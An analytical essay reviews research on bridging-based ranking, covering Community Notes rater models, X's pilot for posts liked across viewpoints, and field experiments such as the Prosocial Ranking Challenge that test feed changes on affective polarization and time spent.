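It is hard to recognize a good judge when nobody knows the right answers. In 2005, Resnick, Nolan Miller and Richard Zeckhauser published a method for this problem called peer prediction. Suppose half the sellers on a site are good, and that 80% of buyers are happy with a good seller but only 20% with a bad one. A happy buyer should then expect a 68% chance that the seller's next buyer will be happy, and an unhappy buyer should expect a 32% chance. The system turns each buyer's report into the matching forecast and pays the buyer according to how well it predicts what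 another buyer says. If the other buyer is honest, a lie replaces the right forecast with the wrong one, so an honest report earns the most on average. This guarantee doesn't hold when buyers lie together, because they can also predict one another's reports.

Partisans create a similar problem on Community Notes. They predict each other's votes very well without saying anything about the quality of a note. Goyal and colleagues show that the obvious fix, trusting raters whose votes are easy to predict, would give more power to the most ideologically extreme raters. Their method therefore removes the effect of viewpoint first and only then asks how closely a rater's remaining judgments follow the estimated quality of notes:

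rating = overall average + rater's leniency + (rater's sensitivity × note intercept) + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The standard model is the special case in which everyone's sensitivity is 1. In the new model, most raters are close to that, with a median of 1.01. A rater at the 1st percentile has about half the normal influence, and one at the 99th has 1.45 times the normal amount. Sensitivity also seems to be a real trait. When the researchers measured it separately in two halves of each person's ratings, the two measurements had a correlation of 0.41 overall and 0.89 among people with at least 500 ratings.

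The researchers tested the method on 45 million ratings of 365,000 notes from the six months before the 2024 presidential election. On notes that eventually drew at least 200 ratings, it needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the standard model's accuracy. Accuracy here meant how closely a model's early estimate matched its own later one, so a model that quickly settled on a wrong answer would also have scored well. To check for this, they ran simulations in which they knew the true quality of every note. With 30% of the raters behaving badly, the new method's error was 0.143, against 0.194 for the standard model.

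They also simulated groups of like-minded raters who tried to suppress good notes from the other side. The attacks still lowered the notes' scores, but the squared displacement was 8–39% smaller than under the standard model. Someone could also exploit a reputation system by voting carefully for months, then using the accumulated influence in one campaign.

If X adopted the method, the most likely benefit would be speed, which the *PNAS* results suggest is valuable. It would probably do less for notes like those in Los Angeles, because they already had plenty of ratings and the method keeps the viewpoint term that lets one side hold a note back. It also doesn't take much influence away from partisans as a group, because a rater's sensitivity is almost unrelated to how extreme their viewpoint is.

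## Does bridging work when it ranks a whole feed?

In 2025 X tried to extend its method from notes to ordinary posts. Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025) reported in June that X would ask a small number of US Community Notes contributors to rate such posts, so that it could develop an open-source algorithm to identify posts liked by people with different perspectives. X used its existing Notes data to find some raters with a range of viewpoints and picked the rest at random.

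One difficulty is that people like posts for different reasons, while raters of notes only have to judge whether a note is helpful. When X asked these raters about posts, the choices included "it makes a meaningful point," "it's funny" and "it doesn't interest me," according to Engadget's *X tests... centrism*. A plain count of likes from both sides doesn't show whether people found a post funny or insightful.

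Votes are also scarcer because there are far more posts than notes, and many posts stop being seen before enough people on both sides have reacted. X asked for ratings only on posts that had drawn some early likes, which saves raters' time but leaves out any post that the ordinary ranking has hardly shown to anyone.

Social Media Today reported that X said the ratings would not affect a post's reach but might later "help spotlight posts" liked by people who normally disagree. On July 24, 2025, X announced that posts with good enough ratings would carry a label saying that people from different perspectives seemed to like them, according to The Express Tribune's *X introduces experiment using Community Notes to identify popular posts*. Only people in the pilot could see the label, and X promised to expand the test gradually. The coverage from that summer mentions no results or changes to feed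 ranking, so it is unclear whether the project ever went further than labeling posts.

### Votes, predictions and classifiers

Counting real votes is the most direct way to find diverse approval. Goldberg and colleagues write in *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) that Meta added positive engagement from diverse users to its comment ranking in 2021. Meta also saw gains from promoting people whose earlier posts had won diverse approval. Using an author's record helps when votes are scarce, because it is available before a new post gets any reactions, but it puts newcomers at a disadvantage.

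A second method is to have a language model predict how an average Republican and an average Democrat would react to a post. The model can score a post as soon as it appears, but the score doesn't reflect actual approval from people on either side, and the prediction may rest on a stereotype of each party.

The third method ignores readers' reactions and looks for certain qualities in the text. Google's Jigsaw unit offers classifiers for this in its Perspective API, which scores comments for traits such as curiosity, compassion and respect. These scores measure how a post is written, not whether it appeals to both sides. In the rent control example, a supporter's sad story about being evicted might score well on compassion even if all three opponents voted it down.

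The methods can also differ in whom they leave out. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) compares sets of eight comments chosen by engagement, by votes showing diverse approval, and by Perspective scores. Roughly, a set passes the paper's test if, whenever at least an eighth of the participants all approve of the same comment, at least one of them approves of a comment in the set. On one question, the set with the most diverse approval failed and the Perspective set passed. A set built to pass the test scored only about 5% lower on diverse approval. On that question, then, a platform could have kept most of the benefit of bridging while gaining something like the balance that Resnick's *Sidelines* algorithm was meant to provide.

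### Bridging can hide the subjects people disagree about

X can publish every note that passes its threshold, but a feed has a limited number of slots, so a post about rent control competes with posts about football. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues explored how bridging would rank 70 million web links shared on Facebook. A simple version could raise the quality of the sites among the top-ranked links, but it could also push down links about controversial topics.

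If 90% of each side likes the duck photograph, it ranks well above the calm post about rent control, which scored 40%. That is an extreme case, but a good post on a divisive subject will often rank below a mediocre one on a pleasant subject. So a platform that wanted to help people understand their opponents' politics could end up showing them less political content.

Votes on Community Notes follow a similar pattern. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) gives publication rates of 27.2% for notes about scams and fraud, 11.3% for notes about guns and 9.0% for notes about COVID and vaccines. The notes on guns and vaccines may have been worse on average, so bridging may not explain the whole gap. But in the same analysis, the notes that bridged most easily used many words related to fraud, which suggests that the topic matters a great deal.

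Milli and colleagues suggest that bridging may need to account for topics. One way is to compare posts only with others on the same subject. If the town's platform reserved one slot in five for rent control, post D would get it without having to outrank posts about ducks. Someone would then have to decide how many slots each subject deserves and how narrowly to define the subjects. If a category is as broad as "politics," posts about disaster relief will probably still outrank posts about abortion.

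### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest field test of these ideas. Resnick is one of its 44 authors, but he had a limited role as one of 15 judges who assessed ranking algorithms that researchers submitted to a contest. A core team then made the final selection and ran the experiment. Three of the five rankings tested came from the contest. The team chose the other two itself. Both were based on Perspective classifiers, and Jigsaw paid part of the cost of testing them.

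Participants installed a Chrome extension on their computers. When someone opened Facebook, Reddit or X, the extension sent roughly the first 50 items to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the person saw them. The control group's feeds went through the same server unchanged, so that everyone had the same delay. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and are in the analysis. The team surveyed them when they joined, again just before the presidential election, and again just before the inauguration. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, though people whose feeds were altered were no more likely to drop out than people in the control group.

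The table gives the estimated effect of each ranking compared with the control group. Daggers mark results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Change to the feed | Affective polarization (SD) | Facebook, minutes a day | X, minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up items with traits such as compassion and curiosity | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042† | −0.37† | +0.48† |
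| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.46† | +0.36† |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044† | −0.38† | +0.19 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones predicted to appeal to both parties | −0.011 | +0.06 | −0.51† |

Across all five rankings combined, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The measure combines how warmly people feel toward each party's voters with how comfortable they are having friends from each party. On the warmth questions alone, the gap between the parties shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, from an average of about 40. Stray and colleagues compare this with a long-run rise of about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the drop would reverse about two and a half years of that rise.

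That comparison makes a small effect sound large. The effect is under 0.05 SD, which is in the range one would expect from the 2024 industry review, and the evidence for it isn't very strong. The team had planned to examine ten main outcomes, and the polarization result would not be significant after a strict correction for testing that many. The 1.5-point figure on its own is significant only at the looser 10% level. In the result's favor, all five estimates are in the same direction, and the team had committed in advance to pooling them.

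About half of the reduction seems to come from people liking their own party less rather than liking the other party more. A smaller gap still counts as less polarization, but it's not quite the increase in mutual appreciation that Resnick has in mind. The team found no significant effect on empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence, well-being or knowledge of the news. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

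People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD. They answered questions such as whether they had learned something useful or seen something bad for the world. Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Add News had the largest decline and also the largest estimated effect on polarization.

### Did the new feeds cost the platforms any time?

Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that bridging need not conflict with a business model that depends on engagement. The gain on X suggests that a platform's existing ranking doesn't always maximize the time users spend there.

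However, the headline figures probably don't describe all five rankings. They are almost identical to the figures for the two Perspective rankings alone, even though the full analysis uses nearly twice as much data. The likely cause is the statistical model, which compares people on the same date who are equally far from the start of their treatment. The team based the control group's start date on the two Perspective rankings, which began first, on September 6. The other three began in October, so they seem to have had no matching controls and to have added nothing to the estimate. The table's figures for each ranking avoid this problem because the team reset the control group's start date each time. The pooled polarization result comes from a different model and is close to the average of the five rankings.

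The separate figures still show gains on X for all five rankings except the one closest to Resnick's proposal, and two of the four gains are significant.

### The Diverse Approval feed

Luke Thorburn, Smitha Milli and four others built this ranking, which altered the feeds of 1,433 people. Every six hours, their software collected recent posts from a fixed list of sources, mainly news media with little partisan slant, civil society groups, governors and members of Congress. The language model GPT-4o-mini scored each post from 1 to 5 on how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican would find it, and did the same for an average Democrat. To qualify, a post needed at least a 3 for both, and the software favored posts with a higher score for the less enthusiastic party, as in the town example.

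When a participant opened a feed, the system replaced the posts about political or social issues with these posts. If such issues made up less than 15% of the feed, it added more. This is a simple form of the topic-by-topic remedy, because political posts competed only with other political posts, and posts on other topics could stay where they were.

The estimated effect of diverse approval on affective polarization was −0.011 SD, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.035. The true effect could be a reduction as large as the estimates for the two most successful rankings, or a small increase. A group this size had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was at least about 0.05 SD, which is larger than the estimate for any of the five rankings. The study didn't detect an effect of diverse approval, but that doesn't show it works less well than the alternatives.

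The result for time is worse for Resnick. People with this feed spent half a minute less on X each day. The average across everyone in the comparison, including people who rarely used X, was about three minutes. People with this feed also made about a quarter fewer likes, shares and other engagements there. Time on Facebook and Reddit hardly changed. The reported margins of error may be too small, because the team's method takes advantage of the many days of data. The team assigned each person to one group for the whole experiment, so a more conventional analysis would allow for differences between people and might give a wider margin for the drop.

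If the drop is real, readers did not find the Diverse Approval feed more absorbing than X's normal feed. But their reported experiences barely changed (−0.010 SD). People with the Challenging Stereotypes feed spent more time on X and reported worse experiences, so more time does not necessarily mean a better experience. Reported experience is arguably the better measure for Resnick's "ice cream" hope, and by that measure the Diverse Approval feed was about as good as the feed it replaced. A company selling advertising would probably care more about the lost time.

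This feed may have been duller than a good bridging feed would be, for several reasons in its design. X's own ranking is personalized, but every participant in this group got political posts from the same pool. The sources were mostly institutions, which are unlikely to supply Resnick's "pearls of wisdom" from an ordinary person on the other side. The threshold of 3 out of 5 from both parties was also low enough that a press release about road repairs could easily pass. Challenging Stereotypes also replaced posts, yet it increased time on X, so replacement can't be the whole explanation. However, it replaced only the most political fifth of the feed, and the replacements were partly matched to each reader's views.

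The predictions of cross-party appeal are another weak point. The team tested its software for recognizing political posts, which was right 89% of the time, but did not systematically validate the scores for cross-party appeal. So the experiment doesn't show whether Republicans and Democrats actually liked the posts. It tested a ranking based on a language model's predictions, and a feed based on real votes from both sides might do better or worse.

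The team also could not change anyone's feed on a phone, where most people use social media. At least 30% of each participant's social media use had to be on a computer, but many could still have seen their usual political posts on their phones. That would weaken any effect on polarization. The Diverse Approval feed started late, on October 5 on X and Reddit and October 21 on Facebook, which left little time before the election survey.

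Like Ovadya, Clementson (2026) stresses in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that rankings also change what people post, which an experiment on a few thousand readers can't capture. Partly for this reason, Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarization more. They may be right, but writers could also learn to imitate whatever the software scores as common ground. That would be easier if the score came from a language model than if it came from the votes of actual opponents.

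### Taking hostility out instead

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) took the opposite approach and tested the effect of hiding or adding hostile political posts. *Science* published a later version in 2025. The participants were 1,256 people who used X in a browser during the summer of 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight warning signs, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four counted as hostile.

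After three days with normal feeds, some participants had these posts moved far down their feeds for a week. Their warmth toward the other party rose by 2.1 points out of 100 compared with a control group. In a parallel experiment, warmth fell by 2.5 points among people who saw more of these posts. Both results only just reached statistical significance, but they run in opposite directions, which is reassuring. People whose feeds had the posts moved down also reported less anger and sadness while reading, but this difference had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

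The 2.1 points that Piccardi and colleagues found reflect only feelings toward the other party, whereas the 1.5 points that Stray and colleagues found also include people feeling less warmly toward their own party. Stray and colleagues nonetheless treat the two results as similar. The week-long experiment was too short to show whether the warmer feelings last, and the six-month experiment gives better evidence on whether they do.

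Still, the two experiments together give more support to demoting hostility than to promoting agreement. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, moving up compassionate and curious posts had no significant effect by itself, but the version that also moved down insults and outrage did. This pattern is tentative, because the difference between those two rankings was not itself significant, and Add News worked without demoting anything. The reason may be that demoting hostility changes what people see more than adding a few posts that both parties find acceptable. Hostile posts were about a tenth of what people saw on X in the Piccardi experiment, and the reduced feed cut them by 91%.

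Demoting hostility may also reduce engagement less than Resnick's opening concession about outrage implies. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. People with the reduced feed did repost 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and the study was too small to rule out a real drop. But in an exploratory analysis, hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones, and both drew more than the rest of the feed. If that is true more generally, a platform could replace hostile politics with calmer politics and lose little engagement, while a simple bridging rule that filled the feed with ducks would lose more because it would remove the calmer politics too.
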